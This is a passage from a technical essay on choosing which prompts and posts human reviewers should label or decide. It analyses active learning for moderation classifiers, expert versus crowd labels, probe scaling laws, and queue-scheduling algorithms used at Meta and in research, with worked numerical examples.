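| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 | 5 | 111 |

The highest multiplier, for hateful threats, is based on about two examples found by random selection. If random selection had found a third, the multiplier would have been about 13 instead of about 20. The multipliers for sexual content and violence are nearly as high and more reliable, because they are based on more examples.

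Finding more harmful prompts helps training only if the classifier learns from them. Markov and colleagues measured the classifier's accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Lowering the threshold for flagging a prompt catches more of the harmful prompts, but usually a smaller share of the flagged prompts is harmful. AUPRC averages that share over the whole range, so a perfect classifier gets 1 and one that guesses gets roughly the share of all prompts that are harmful. The active strategy improved AUPRC more than random selection did in every category. Markov and colleagues report an improvement of up to tenfold for rare categories, which is possible only where AUPRC started below 0.1.

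The test set had about 5,500 production prompts. A random set of that size would contain about five cases of self-harm and two hateful threats. Unless the team added harmful examples, the results for the rarest categories depend on how the classifier ranked a handful of prompts. The team also ran each strategy only once, so luck could account for part of the gain, though it is unlikely to explain an improvement in all eight categories.

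#### Which stream produced the gain?

The experiment compared the three streams combined against random selection, so it does not show that uncertainty sampling produced the gain. The high-scoring stream alone could explain most of the extra harmful prompts. Suppose a classifier is as accurate as the illustrative reviewer, flagging 90% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones. If 0.09% of the traffic involves self-harm, about 1.6% of the flagged prompts will, which is 18 times the share in a random sample. Self-harm prompts made up 1.85% of those the active strategy selected.

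Very different contributions from the streams would also give the same total. If each stream supplied a third of the labels and 3.4% of the random third was undesired, the undesired share could have been 50% among prompts scoring near 0.5 and 68% among high-scoring ones, or 20% and 98%. The equal split is only an example, because Markov and colleagues changed the mixture over time.

They also adjusted the selection for variety. After pooling the streams, they grouped prompts by certain shared metadata and sampled from the groups with weights proportional to the square root of each group's size. A group of 10,000 prompts would get ten times the weight of a group of 100, instead of 100 times. This adjustment may have improved the classifier regardless of the chosen prompts' scores.

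Measuring how much high scores and uncertainty each contributed would take at least two more runs, each using one stream alone. Each run would need about 6,000 labels, which would take a review team 20 weeks at the 300 a week assumed earlier. Markov and colleagues called their strategy quite simple and planned more rigorous comparisons. They had not tried diversity sampling, which deliberately spreads labels over different kinds of text, because it would have taken too much computation.

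### Public examples and production traffic

The source of the labelled examples also mattered a great deal. In a separate experiment, Markov and colleagues trained classifiers on about 90,000 labelled public examples, then added 69,000 synthetic ones, and then 60,000 labelled prompts from production. They also trained one on the public examples plus 100,000 unlabelled production prompts. The table gives the AUPRC of each classifier on production traffic, averaged over three training runs.

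| Category | Public examples | Public examples and unlabelled production prompts | Public and synthetic examples | Public, synthetic and labelled production examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.730 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Hateful content | 0.417 | 0.491 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.369 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.281 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.453 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

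The classifier trained only on public data was poor at detecting self-harm in production, with an AUPRC of 0.063. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised this to 0.086, and then adding 60,000 production labels raised it to 0.621. The two additions were similar in size, so the amount of data alone can't explain the gain from the production labels. Public datasets often consist of short texts from Twitter or Wikipedia, while production prompts were usually much longer and often included worked examples for the language model to imitate.

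Domain adversarial training used the unlabelled production prompts to improve the classifier. One part of the network is trained to distinguish public text from production text, while the rest is trained to produce features that make this difficult. The classifier then relies less on clues, such as length, that happen to correlate with harm in the public data. For graphic violence, this did about as well as adding both the synthetic examples and the production labels, but for self-harm it closed less than half of the gap.

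Its benefit shrank once the team had production labels. It then raised accuracy on self-harm content only from 0.621 to 0.632, and reduced accuracy on hateful content from 0.843 to 0.818. A team launching a new service could therefore use it while production labels are scarce, then check whether it still helps as more labels accumulate.

### Google's 500 expert labels

The best-known recent claim about saving labels comes from work on advertising safety at Google. In *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, Krause and Chang (2025) replaced about 100,000 training labels from crowd workers with fewer than 500 from experts, and the larger of their two models agreed with experts more often as a result.

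The selection starts with a language model that has a written description of the target, such as clickbait, but little or no training on labelled examples:

1. The model labels a large collection of ads as clickbait or benign. Fewer than 1% really are clickbait, and it misses many of them.
2. Software groups similar ads into clusters, separately for the two labels. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the model may be confusing the two.
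3. Within the overlaps, the software finds pairs of ads that are very similar but have different labels, and sends them to experts. If there are too many pairs for the budget, it prefers those that cover more of the collection.
4. The team splits the expert labels at random into two sets, one for testing the model and one for training it. It retrains the model on the training set and starts again.

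The process stops when the model's labels agree with the experts' as well as the experts' agree with each other, or when the model stops improving. The method finds places where the model labels two similar ads differently and, unlike uncertainty sampling, doesn't need the model's confidence scores. Sampling from several such places keeps near-duplicates from using up the whole labeling budget.

#### What the agreement scores mean

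Experts disagree about what counts as clickbait, so Krause and Chang used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what two annotators would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. About 40% of the ads in the final expert sets were positive. If two annotators each label 40% of ads clickbait independently of the content, they agree on 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of them. A kappa of 0.36 therefore corresponds to agreement on about 69% of the ads, and 0.56 to about 79%.

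| Kappa with experts | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Model with 1.8 billion parameters, crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Same model, selected expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Model with 3.25 billion parameters, crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Same model, selected expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Crowd workers | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Other experts | 0.81 | 0.78 |

Only the 3.25-billion-parameter model improved, with kappa rising by 55% to 65%. It then agreed with experts nearly as well as the crowd workers did, but far less well than other experts did. The smaller model performed about equally well on either set of labels. This is a large saving in labels, but the model agreed poorly with experts either way, probably because it was too small for the task.

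#### Selection or better labels?

The team chose the two sets of labels differently, but experts also labelled one set and crowd workers the other, and about 40% of the expert set was positive compared with 5% of the crowd set. Any of these differences could have produced the gain. Krause and Chang observed that expert labels reliably beat crowd labels only when the experts' agreement with each other, measured by kappa, is above 0.8.

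A fair test of the selection would have experts label an equal number of ads chosen without the clustering. A random sample would be a weak baseline, because 400 random ads would include fewer than four examples of clickbait. A better baseline would draw half its ads at random from those the first model labelled clickbait and half from the rest. If a classifier trained on these ads did much worse, the difference could be attributed to the search for confusing pairs.

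The test ads also came from the selection process, so they resembled the expert training set more than ordinary traffic does. This favours the models trained on that set. Telling confusing ads apart is useful, but an operator would also need to test the model on a random sample of ads to know how often it errs in production.

#### How large was the saving?

About 250 expert labels replaced about 100,000 crowd labels on the harder task, and 400 to 450 did so on the easier one, which is about 220 to 400 times fewer labels. The "10,000x" in the title is the largest reduction in data that Krause and Chang report for larger models in production, with the same or better quality. They published no measurements for those systems.

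The saving in reviewers' work was smaller than the saving in training examples. The easier task also needed about 250 expert-labelled ads for testing, and two experts rated each training ad. If two experts also rated each test ad, the 650 ads took 1,300 ratings, about 1/77 of the number of crowd labels. The process would then save money only if one expert rating cost less than 77 crowd labels.

That could easily be true of clickbait. In some fields, though, expert labels cost far more than crowd labels, because judging whether a question about a pathogen is dangerous, for example, may require years of training. Experts might still be worth paying for if crowd workers cannot make the judgement at all.

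### When selection helps less

Active learning did no better than random selection in one experiment on reward models, which learn to predict which of two texts people would prefer and are used to help train chatbots. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained an ensemble on different resamples of the data, as in the committees described earlier, and used its disagreements to choose which comparisons people should label.

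The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, but its disagreement was only weakly related to its errors. Gleave and Irving suspected that its members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained language model. A moderation team would face the same risk if it built a committee by fine-tuning one language model several times. To check, the team could have people label a random sample of prompts and compare the committee's error rate where its members disagree with its error rate where they agree. If the rates are similar, disagreement is a poor way to choose which prompts to label.

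Results on abusive language were more favourable. In *Is More Data Better?*, Kirk, Vidgen and Hale (2022) simulated active learning on two already labelled datasets, varying the share of abusive texts. Their classifiers needed only a fraction of the labels to perform as well as classifiers trained on the full dataset, and the advantage was greatest when abuse was rare.

If half the texts in a pool are abusive, a random sample is already half abusive, so even perfect selection could only double the number of abusive texts found. If 5% are abusive, perfect selection could find up to 20 times as many as random sampling. At the 0.09% that OpenAI found for self-harm, the limit is about 1,100 times. Selection can also help by finding more informative examples, but in a balanced pool it loses one of its main advantages. Savings on live traffic could therefore be much larger than those measured on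 a balanced benchmark.

#### What the labels cost

The number of labels is a poor measure of savings when some labels cost more than others. *On Minimizing Cost in Legal Document Review Workflows* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) studied how lawyers use a classifier to find the documents relevant to a court case.

Lawyers can keep reading the highest-scoring documents and retraining the classifier as they go, or they can first label a training set and then have a separate team review what the classifier finds. Yang and colleagues found that which approach was cheaper depended strongly on how much a training label cost compared with an ordinary review, and on whether relevant documents took longer to review than irrelevant ones. The best selection rule and the best time to stop also depended on how common the relevant documents were, how hard they were to recognise, and how large the collection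 was.

As an invented example, suppose the first approach takes 1,900 readings, and the second takes 300 training labels and 1,400 reviews. If every reading costs 1 unit, including those for training labels, the second approach is cheaper, at 1,700 units. If senior lawyers must supply the training labels at 5 units each, the second approach costs 2,900 units, which is 1,000 more than the first, even though it needs 200 fewer readings.

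The same comparison applies to a chatbot. Reviewing the pesticide question saves about 0.73 units by improving the decision on that prompt. If the review costs 0.5 units, it is worth doing even if nobody trains on the label, so the label comes at effectively no extra cost. Reviewing the slang prompt at 50% is worthwhile only if its label improves the classifier enough to cover the whole cost of the review. A team that already reviews thousands of prompts to decide cases should therefore ask how much additional training labels would add to the ones it has.

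#### Choosing who labels

Most selection rules assume that any competent reviewer would give the same label. In *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, van der Meer and colleagues (2024) dropped that assumption and selected annotators as well as texts. They aimed to capture the range of opinions with fewer labels, and to judge a classifier partly by how well it represented minority views.

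Across seven subjective tasks, choosing which annotators labeled each text made better use of labels, but the method needed a large and varied group of people available for each text. A platform with thousands of moderators might have such a group, while a small specialist team would have few opinions to choose from. The goal also differs between uses. When a written policy has a definite answer, operators want reviewers to apply it consistently, and disagreement may only mean that someone needs more training. But a question such as whether a joke about a religion is offensive may have no single right answer.

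### Labels written by language models

Language models can also replace some human labelers. Xia and colleagues divide recent methods into those in which people write the labels, those in which a language model does, and hybrids that try to combine human judgement with the model's low cost. Google's process is a hybrid in which a language model labels every ad and experts label only the confusing pairs.

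Zhang, Luo and colleagues, in *SIEVE*, wanted to filter huge collections of web text for training language models, but having OpenAI's GPT-4o read everything would have been too expensive. They used active learning to choose a small number of texts for GPT-4o to label, then trained T5, a much smaller language model, on those labels to do the filtering. On five filtering tasks, *SIEVE* matched GPT-4o's accuracy at about 1% of the cost.

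Most of that saving comes from using the small model. It can filter up to 500 texts for the price of one GPT-4o call, so filtering a million texts can cost as little as 2,000 calls. If the total is 1% of the cost of a million calls, that leaves the price of 8,000 calls for labels and training. If choosing texts at random tripled the cost of labelling and training, the total would still be only 2.6%. In that case, active learning would account for 1.6 of the 99 percentage points saved.

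Matching GPT-4o is also a limited goal for a safety classifier. If GPT-4o mislabels a coded request for a weapon, the small model learns the same mistake, and collecting more labels from GPT-4o repeats it. People need to check a sample of GPT-4o's labels against their own judgement, including some on prompts where the two models agree.

OpenAI's earlier experience shows that labels from language models can do harm when a team already has good ones. Markov and colleagues had GPT-3 write about twice as many examples as their existing training set contained. They assumed that each text matched its prompt, so they labeled anything written in response to a request for harmful text as harmful. Adding these examples made the classifier worse. They suspected that wrong labels were the cause, and noted that researchers who reported benefits from generated examples had usually started with few or no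 real labels.

GPT-3 was useful when people checked its output. For categories that remained rare after several rounds of active learning, the team gave it real examples to imitate and had annotators label what it wrote, which noticeably improved the classifier. Current models are several generations newer and would probably follow such instructions more reliably. Checking a sample of their output before adding the rest to the training data would still show whether they had.

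Human labels need checking. Markov and colleagues periodically split their training data in half, trained a classifier on each half and used it to score the other. They flagged every example where the classifier disagreed with the existing label and audited a random portion of them. If more than 30% of the audited labels were wrong, people relabelled all the flagged examples. A team that saves labels through active learning has to use some of the saved labels for this kind of correction, and each mistake matters more when the training set is small.

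### What a label buys without active selection

A team deciding whether active learning is worth the trouble also needs to know how much more labels would help without it. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) provides a baseline. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 language models from five families, using between 32 and a million labels, with training examples drawn at random from each dataset.

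They measured a probe's error as the probability that it ranks a random pair of examples in the wrong order, for instance by scoring a harmless request above a harmful one. This equals 1 − AUROC, where AUROC is the area under the ROC curve from the previous section. A probe that guesses has an error of 0.5, and a perfect one has 0.

The error depends on the number of labels, D, and on the size of the language model, N, in billions of parameters:

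E(N) = A × N^(−α)

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

The first formula gives the floor, the lowest error a probe on a model of that size can reach with enough labels. In the second, 0.5 − E(N) is the distance between guessing and the floor, and the fraction after it is the share of that distance that remains. The constants A, α and B depend on the task and the family of models. For telling true statements from false ones with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, A is 0.147, α is 0.216 and B is 3,427.

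Qwen2.5-7B has about 7.6 billion parameters, so its floor is 0.147 × 7.6^(−0.216) ≈ 0.095. The table shows what effect 1,000 more labels would have at three stages.

| Labels already collected | Error | Reduction from 1,000 more labels | Fewer mistakes per 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.319 | 0.069 | 692 |
| 10,000 | 0.140 | 0.004 | 37 |
| 100,000 | 0.100 | 0.00005 | 0.5 |

Adding 1,000 labels brings about 1,400 times as much benefit at the first stage as at the last. Once the number of labels, D, is large, the benefit of another label falls with the square of D, so a team with ten times as many labels gains about a hundredth as much from the next one. The formula's predictions typically differ from the measured errors by about 0.03, and by 0.115 at worst, so the small differences in the table are only estimates, but the measured curves also level off as labels are added.

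When a probe's error rate is near its floor, saving a very large number of labels can correspond to only a tiny improvement in accuracy. Suppose a selection rule makes a probe trained on 1,000 labels as accurate as one trained on 2,000 random labels. The rule saves 1,000 labels, and the probe makes 692 fewer mistakes per 10,000 pairs than it would with 1,000 random labels. If another rule makes 100,000 labels as useful as 200,000 random ones, it saves 100 times as many labels but prevents only about 25 mistakes per 10,000 pairs.

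The same effect could have inflated Google's comparison. Krause and Chang used about 100,000 crowd labels as their baseline and did not report how well the models did with fewer. If 5,000 crowd labels would have done as well, using expert labels would have cut the number of labels needed by a factor of about 11 to 20. A team testing a selection rule should therefore train its baseline on several numbers of labels and find the smallest that matches the rule's accuracy.

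#### Using a different model instead

When more labels bring little improvement, a larger language model may help more. Under Wu and Wei's formula, a 7.6-billion-parameter model trained on 100,000 labels would make about 145 fewer mistakes per 10,000 pairs if its size were doubled, but only about 50 fewer if it had unlimited labels. Larger models also need fewer labels to approach their error floor, the error rate they would have with unlimited labels. The smallest Qwen2.5 model needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to that floor, and the largest needed about 240.

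In one example, a team has 10,000 labels and wants an error of 0.13. The formula predicts it would need 14,900 labels with the 7B model but only 7,230 with the 14B model. If the labels apply equally well to the larger model, the team already has enough to reach its target with that model. It would have to pay for the extra computation, but reviewers could spend their time on other work.

A simple probe that reads one layer at the last token (a word or piece of a word) did better with few labels than a probe that reads every layer at every token, but worse with many. On Qwen2.5-32B, the two were equally accurate at about 9,100 labels. A team with 2,000 labels might therefore gain more from switching to the simpler probe than from a better way of choosing the next 1,000 examples to label.

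#### Constructed pairs and rare harms

Wu and Wei's examples differ from real traffic in ways that affect how much selection helps. They built their datasets from pairs of texts that are identical except for the part that determines the label. For general harm, they had Anthropic's Claude rewrite requests from public collections and produce a harmless version of each. One pair consists of a question about which printer makes passable twenty-pound notes at home and the same question about stage money.

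The pairs were designed to be difficult. On 14 public safety datasets, a method that looked only at which words a text contained could separate the labels fairly well. On seven of those datasets, a probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.90 with 32 labels, so no selection rule could save many labels there. The constructed pairs are closer to the confusing ads that Google's method searches for, so a random draw from them may teach a classifier more than a random draw from traffic.

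Half the examples in the constructed data are also positive, so a thousand random labels include about 500 harmful examples. A thousand random prompts from OpenAI's traffic would include about one case of self-harm. At the rates in OpenAI's comparison, collecting 500 cases of self-harm would take about 556,000 random labels or 27,000 chosen by the active strategy. Much of the benefit of selection in live traffic comes from finding harmful examples, and Wu and Wei's formula leaves out this benefit because their datasets already contain such examples.

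## Dividing limited reviewer time

Reviewers have to split their working hours between deciding cases and labeling examples to train the classifier. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) lists this split among the planning problems at Facebook, which had thousands of reviewers at the time. The earlier calculations measure the value of each review in expected loss, but a team with a fixed number of minutes also has to consider how long each review takes.

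### Value per minute

Suppose a shift has 80 minutes of reviewer time, the queue in the table below, and reviewers with the illustrative error rates. For the long conversations, the loss is 1,000 units for letting a harmful one continue and 10 for wrongly closing a harmless one. Both are ten times the usual loss, so a review prevents ten times as much loss as it would on the pesticide question.

| Waiting in the queue | Number | Minutes each | Units saved each | Units saved per minute |
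|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions scored 2% | 60 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 1.46 |
| Short questions scored 5% | 40 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| One-page prompts scored 0.5% | 100 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Long conversations scored 2% | 4 | 20 | 7.31 | 0.37 |

If reviewers start with the highest value per item, the four conversations fill the shift and they save about 29 units. A conversation is worth ten pesticide questions but takes as long to read as 40, so reviewers save more by starting with the highest value per minute. They then read all the short questions and 30 of the one-page prompts, and save about 72 units.

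The last reviews that fit into the shift save 0.40 units per minute, which is the cut-off. Any review that saves less per minute displaces a better one. Reading one conversation, for example, would save 7.3 units but displace 20 one-page prompts that would save 8.0. A review that saves v units and takes t minutes is worth doing if v > λt, where λ is the cut-off. One more minute of reviewer time would save λ units, so a manager can compare λ with the cost of hiring.

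The cut-off also sets the minimum expected benefit that justifies a review when calculating the uncertainty band. At 0.40 units per minute, a half-minute review needs an expected benefit of at least 0.20 units, so the band for short questions narrows from 0.056%–8.7% to 0.28%–6.8%. With 160 minutes, reviewers would finish everything except the conversations, the cut-off would fall to 0.37, and the band would widen slightly.

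If a label also improves later decisions, the operator adds the saving from those decisions to the label's value before dividing by the minutes of review. The label for the new phrase that was either a game or a code word was worth about 731 units, so that phrase would go to the top of this queue.

Facebook used a similar measure. Makhijani and colleagues define a job's "review value" as the rate of bad experiences a review prevents relative to the cost and effort of reviewing. A simple version depends on predicted views, severity and review time. They aim to maximise review value for a fixed supply of reviewer time.

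### When this ranking fails

Ranking by value per minute depends on the same assumptions as ranking by value. It also requires that any reviewer can take any item and that each review is short compared with the shift. The last condition matters least, because the loss can never exceed the value of the first review that does not fit, which is a small share of the total for a team that does thousands of reviews a day. For example, if 20 minutes remain for a one-minute prompt worth 0.40 and a 20-minute conversation worth 7.31, the prompt ranks first, and reviewing it leaves too little time for the conversation.

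#### Near-duplicates and batches

Near-duplicates are a bigger problem. One correct label on a prompt with the new phrase settles the other 999, but a ranking calculated once, at the start of the shift, would still put all 1,000 at the top. The operator can avoid this by recalculating the values after each verdict, but that is impractical if many reviewers work at once or if retraining takes all night. The operator then has to choose a whole batch of prompts before seeing any of the labels.

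Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019) proposed a way to do this in *BatchBALD*. Adding up the BALD scores of several prompts counts shared information more than once. BatchBALD instead measures the information in all the labels together:

BatchBALD(x₁, …, x_b) = H(all b labels jointly) − average over the models of H(all b labels jointly, given that model)

Two near-identical copies of the slang prompt each have a BALD score of 0.71 bits. Their scores add up to 1.43 bits, but their BatchBALD score as a pair is only 0.88. The second label adds just 0.17 bits, so an unrelated prompt with a BALD score of 0.3 would be a better second choice, even though it ranks far lower on its own.

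Comparing every possible batch would take too long, so the algorithm builds the batch one prompt at a time, always adding the one that contributes the most new information. Kirsch and colleagues proved that this yields at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the information in the best possible batch. In their tests on handwritten digits, with several slightly altered copies of each image, ordinary BALD did worse than random selection, and BatchBALD avoided this problem. An operator could choose batches by joint expected risk reduction in the same way, so that reviewers do not spend their time on near-copies instead of other useful prompts.

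#### Reviewers with different skills

Suppose two reviewers have an hour each. One reads only English, and the other reads English and Tagalog. There is an hour of English prompts to review and an hour of Tagalog prompts. Reviewing the English prompts saves 1.46 units per minute, and reviewing the Tagalog prompts saves 0.80. If the bilingual reviewer takes the most valuable prompts first, the two reviewers finish the English prompts together in half an hour. The bilingual reviewer then has time for only half the Tagalog prompts while the English-only reviewer sits idle, and the saving is about 112 units. If the bilingual reviewer reads only Tagalog, they finish both sets within the hour, and the saving is about 136 units.

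The better plan depends on what each reviewer could do instead, so different groups need different cut-offs. In this example, extra time from a reviewer who reads only English adds nothing, while extra time from one who reads Tagalog may help a lot.

A plan that matches skills to work can still fail if it leaves too little slack. In a small example, Makhijani and colleagues simulated moving one queue from reviewers in India and the Philippines to reviewers in Texas. The work rose about 3%, from 1,601 to 1,653 hours, still within the 1,660 hours available. But the average time from a job's arrival to its decision rose sevenfold, from 189 to 1,343 seconds, because reviewers who are busy 99.6% of the time have almost no time to clear a backlog after a sudden rush.

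### A second opinion or a new prompt

A reviewed prompt can go back into the same ranking with its updated probability of harm. Whether a second review is worth the time depends on the first verdict.

A second opinion on the pesticide question is worth nothing if the first reviewer calls it harmful, because a "harmless" verdict could not bring the probability of harm below the blocking threshold. If the first reviewer calls it harmless, a second opinion is worth about 0.14 units, because a "harmful" verdict would lead the system to block the question. Spending half a minute reviewing a new pesticide question would save 0.73 units, so the new question should come first.

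The order reverses for a prompt scored 0.05% that a reviewer calls harmful, perhaps during a random audit, because its second review is worth 0.75, as calculated earlier. Both results assume that reviewers' mistakes are independent. The operator also needs to know how often each reviewer errs. Facebook built a statistical tool that, according to Makhijani and colleagues, estimates reviewers' error rates from their decisions and combines several verdicts on the same item.

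Chen, Lin and Zhou (2013) studied the same choice for paid crowd workers in *Optimistic Knowledge Gradient Policy for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowdsourcing*. They assumed that each item has an unknown chance of getting a "harmful" vote, that the right answer is the one most workers would give, and that both kinds of error are equally bad. A natural rule, called the knowledge gradient, is to buy the vote that is expected to most increase the probability of ending with the right answer. The table shows this expected increase when every chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start.

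| Votes so far | Expected gain from one more vote | Gain if the vote turns out the more helpful way |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One on each side | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| One | 0 | 0.125 |
| Two that agree | 0 | 0.06 |

After a single vote, a second has no expected gain, because a vote that agrees leaves the answer unchanged and one that disagrees only produces a tie. The knowledge gradient looks only one step ahead, so it can get stuck with one vote on most items, however large the budget. The optimistic version ranks items by the last column, which is always positive, so it keeps returning to doubtful items. Chen and colleagues proved that this version gets every item right as the budget grows without limit.

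The table ranks a new item above any repeat, and an item with a split vote above one with a single vote. The order can differ when the losses are 100 and 1, as the flagged prompt at 0.05% shows. A safety team should therefore still look beyond the next vote, but calculate the gains from its own losses.

### Harm that builds up in the queue

The rankings so far don't count the harm a post does while it waits for review. Queueing theory calls the loss from each period of waiting a holding cost. Delays in chatbot review can have a holding cost too, for instance when a suspicious account keeps sending requests before anyone looks at it. Blocked users also wait, and a "harmless" verdict on the pesticide question may be useless to a parent who has already given up.

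Meta, which owns Facebook, has published parts of its methods for ranking posts. One formula in *QUEST* monitors posts that are spreading fast:

priority = predicted views × max(1, w₁p₁, w₂p₂, w₃p₃)

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the estimated probabilities that a post is about civic matters, health or COVID, and the weights w set how much to favour each topic. In simulations that kept the three weights equal, setting them to about 4 achieved at least half of the possible gain in coverage of these topics, with only a modest fall in overall coverage. Another formula adds the probability that a case will need escalation to a term that grows with waiting time. The waiting-time term helps keep less urgent cases from waiting past their deadline. Giving it more weight reduced missed deadlines but made urgent cases wait longer.

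These plots use simulated data, and Makhijani and colleagues hid the numbers on the vertical axes to protect company information. Outside readers can see the direction of each trade-off but not how much harm the methods prevented.

#### Recalibrating the scores with a bandit

Rankings like these depend on accurate predictions of severity. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta combines many risk models, some handcrafted and some learned, into a single ranking score. According to the paper, different models become the most reliable as violations change, and models are also added and altered. Meta therefore updates the calibration with a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns from the results of its choices and sometimes tries an uncertain option to learn more about it.

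As Lykouris and Weng describe it, the algorithm learns a factor for each model and range of scores from reviewers' verdicts. It adds a margin to factors that are still uncertain, then multiplies each model's score by the total. The highest result from any model is the post's estimated severity. For example, suppose an established model scores one post 0.8, with a factor of 0.50 and a margin of 0.02. The result is 0.8 × 0.52, or about 0.42. A new model scores another post 0.6, with a factor of 0.50 and a margin of 0.40, so the result is 0.6 × 0.90, or 0.54. The second post ranks higher because little is known about the new model. The margin shrinks as reviewers check such posts and learn how reliable the model is.

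To account for views, the system gives each post an integrity value:

integrity value = (predicted future views + a constant) × severity

When a reviewer becomes free, the algorithm picks the post whose estimated integrity value is changing fastest. But only posts that reach reviewers produce new verdicts, and the margin is the only thing that makes the algorithm explore.

### When future harm is uncertain

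A view forecast can be right on average and still lead to a poor order of review. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a system that receives one text post and one video per period but can review only one post per period. An unreviewed text post causes a loss of 2 in each of five periods. An unreviewed video causes a loss of 3 in its first period. Half the videos then cause no further loss, while the other half go viral and cause a loss of 6 in each of the next four periods.

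Two standard rules work badly here. Under the first, reviewers take the item with the highest current cost, which is the video, at 3 versus 2 for the text. Under the second, they take the item with the highest expected remaining cost, which is also the video, at an average of 15 versus 10 for the text. Reviewers following either rule never get to the texts, and the loss is 10 units per period.

Reviewers do better if they leave each new video for one period to see whether it goes viral. If it does, they review it next; otherwise, they read a new text. Waiting adds a loss of 3 units per period, and half the texts go unreviewed at a loss of 10 units each, so the total loss is 8 units per period instead of 10. The loss is lower because reviewers never spend time on a video that nobody else will watch.

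The general algorithm compares reviewing an item now with waiting, using a price γ for one review. This price plays the same part as the cut-off value. If c(i) is the loss from one more period of waiting in state i, the lowest expected cost is:

V(i) = min{γ, c(i) + expected V of the next state}

The second term in the brackets determines the item's place in the ranking. In the example, γ is 10, the value of one more text review. A new video gets 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 8, a new text gets 10, and a video that has gone viral gets 16. These scores produce the better order. Gocmen and colleagues proved that, for an overloaded system, the gap between this method and the best possible one grows only with the square root of the system's size, so the gap per item approaches zero as the system grows.

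They also give a simpler version for real platforms:

priority = probability of a violation × (views in the last period + predicted value of min{γ, remaining views})

Capping the views at γ lowers the priority of posts with a small chance of a huge audience. Suppose two posts are equally likely to break the rules. One has a 1% chance of getting a million more views and otherwise gets none, and the other is certain to get 8,000. The first has the higher expected number of views, 10,000. With a cap of 5,000, the first counts as 50 views and the second as 5,000, so reviewers read the second and return to the first only if it starts to spread. This works only if the system updates its ranking often enough to notice when a post starts spreading.

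In simulations, the capped rule reduced views of violating posts by at least 3.6% compared with rules that platforms use, across a wide range of reviewing capacity. It needed 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours to prevent the same number of these views. The view counts came from real YouTube videos, but the probabilities of a violation were synthetic. The advantage persisted when those probabilities were poorly calibrated. Platforms would still need a live trial to show that they can save this many hours, because a real system's view forecasts and violation scores may be wrong about the same posts.

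### Weighing each review against the queue

The cut-off value changes from hour to hour, because posts arrive in bursts and reviewers go home. Lykouris and Weng designed an algorithm, BACID, that adjusts to this without forecasting either. For now, suppose the system already knows how harmful each type of post is on average and how much posts of that type vary. In each period it takes three steps:

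1. **Classify.** Keep the new post if keeping has the lower expected loss, and otherwise remove it.
2. **Admit.** Calculate the loss from never reviewing the post, r × ℓ, where r is the expected loss per period from the better automatic action and ℓ is the number of periods in which people view the post. Send the post to the review queue if β × r × ℓ ≥ Q, where Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting.
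3. **Schedule.** Multiply the number of waiting posts of each type by how fast reviewers handle that type, and review the oldest post of the type with the highest result.

The second step compares the loss that a review could avoid with the congestion it would add. The constant β puts the two on the same scale, and Lykouris and Weng set it to 1/√(Kℓ_max), where K is the number of types and ℓ_max is the longest lifetime. With two types and a longest lifetime of 200 periods, β is 1/20. A post with r = 0.5 and a lifetime of 200 then has a scaled loss of 5, so the system admits it if no more than five similar posts are waiting. A post with r = 0.1 and the same lifetime has a scaled loss of 1, so the system admits it only if at most one is waiting. The queue length therefore serves as the cut-off value, rising when reviewers fall behind and falling when they catch up.

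#### The benchmark and the guarantees

No system can avoid all loss when there are too few reviewers, so Lykouris and Weng compare BACID with an idealised planner. The planner knows all future arrivals and reviewing capacity, can divide posts into fractions, and reviews the posts it admits without delay. Its reviews must still fit within the available capacity in each stretch of at most w periods. Without this limit, the planner would be unrealistically good. For example, if all posts arrived in the first half of the year and all reviewers worked in the second half, it could assign the posts to those reviewers even though every post had expired.

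The average regret is the extra loss per period compared with this planner:

regret = (expected loss of the algorithm − loss of the planner) / T

where T is the number of periods. In an example with one new post per period and enough capacity to review half of them, sending nothing to reviewers gives a regret of at least rℓ/2. Sending everything gives at least rℓ/6, because the queue keeps growing until most posts expire before anyone reads them. A fixed band does as badly as sending nothing in the worst case, when every post that arrives falls outside it.

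Ignoring constants, BACID's regret is at most w√(Kℓ_max) + K. If posts stay visible 100 times as long, the regret of the two simple policies can grow 100-fold, while the main term in BACID's guarantee grows tenfold. Lykouris and Weng showed that no fixed deterministic rule can do much better, because in some settings every such rule has regret of at least √ℓ_max/6.

The simulation covered 500,000 periods and two types of post. Reviewing capacity alternated between 4,000 periods of high capacity and 1,000 of low, and on average it covered about 63% of arrivals. BACID's regret stayed close to zero for lifetimes from 50 to 500 periods. The regret of the policies that ignored the queue generally rose in proportion to the lifetime. One of these policies adjusted to each period's arrivals and staffing, so a good staffing forecast did not make up for ignoring the actual backlog.

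### Deciding and teaching from one budget

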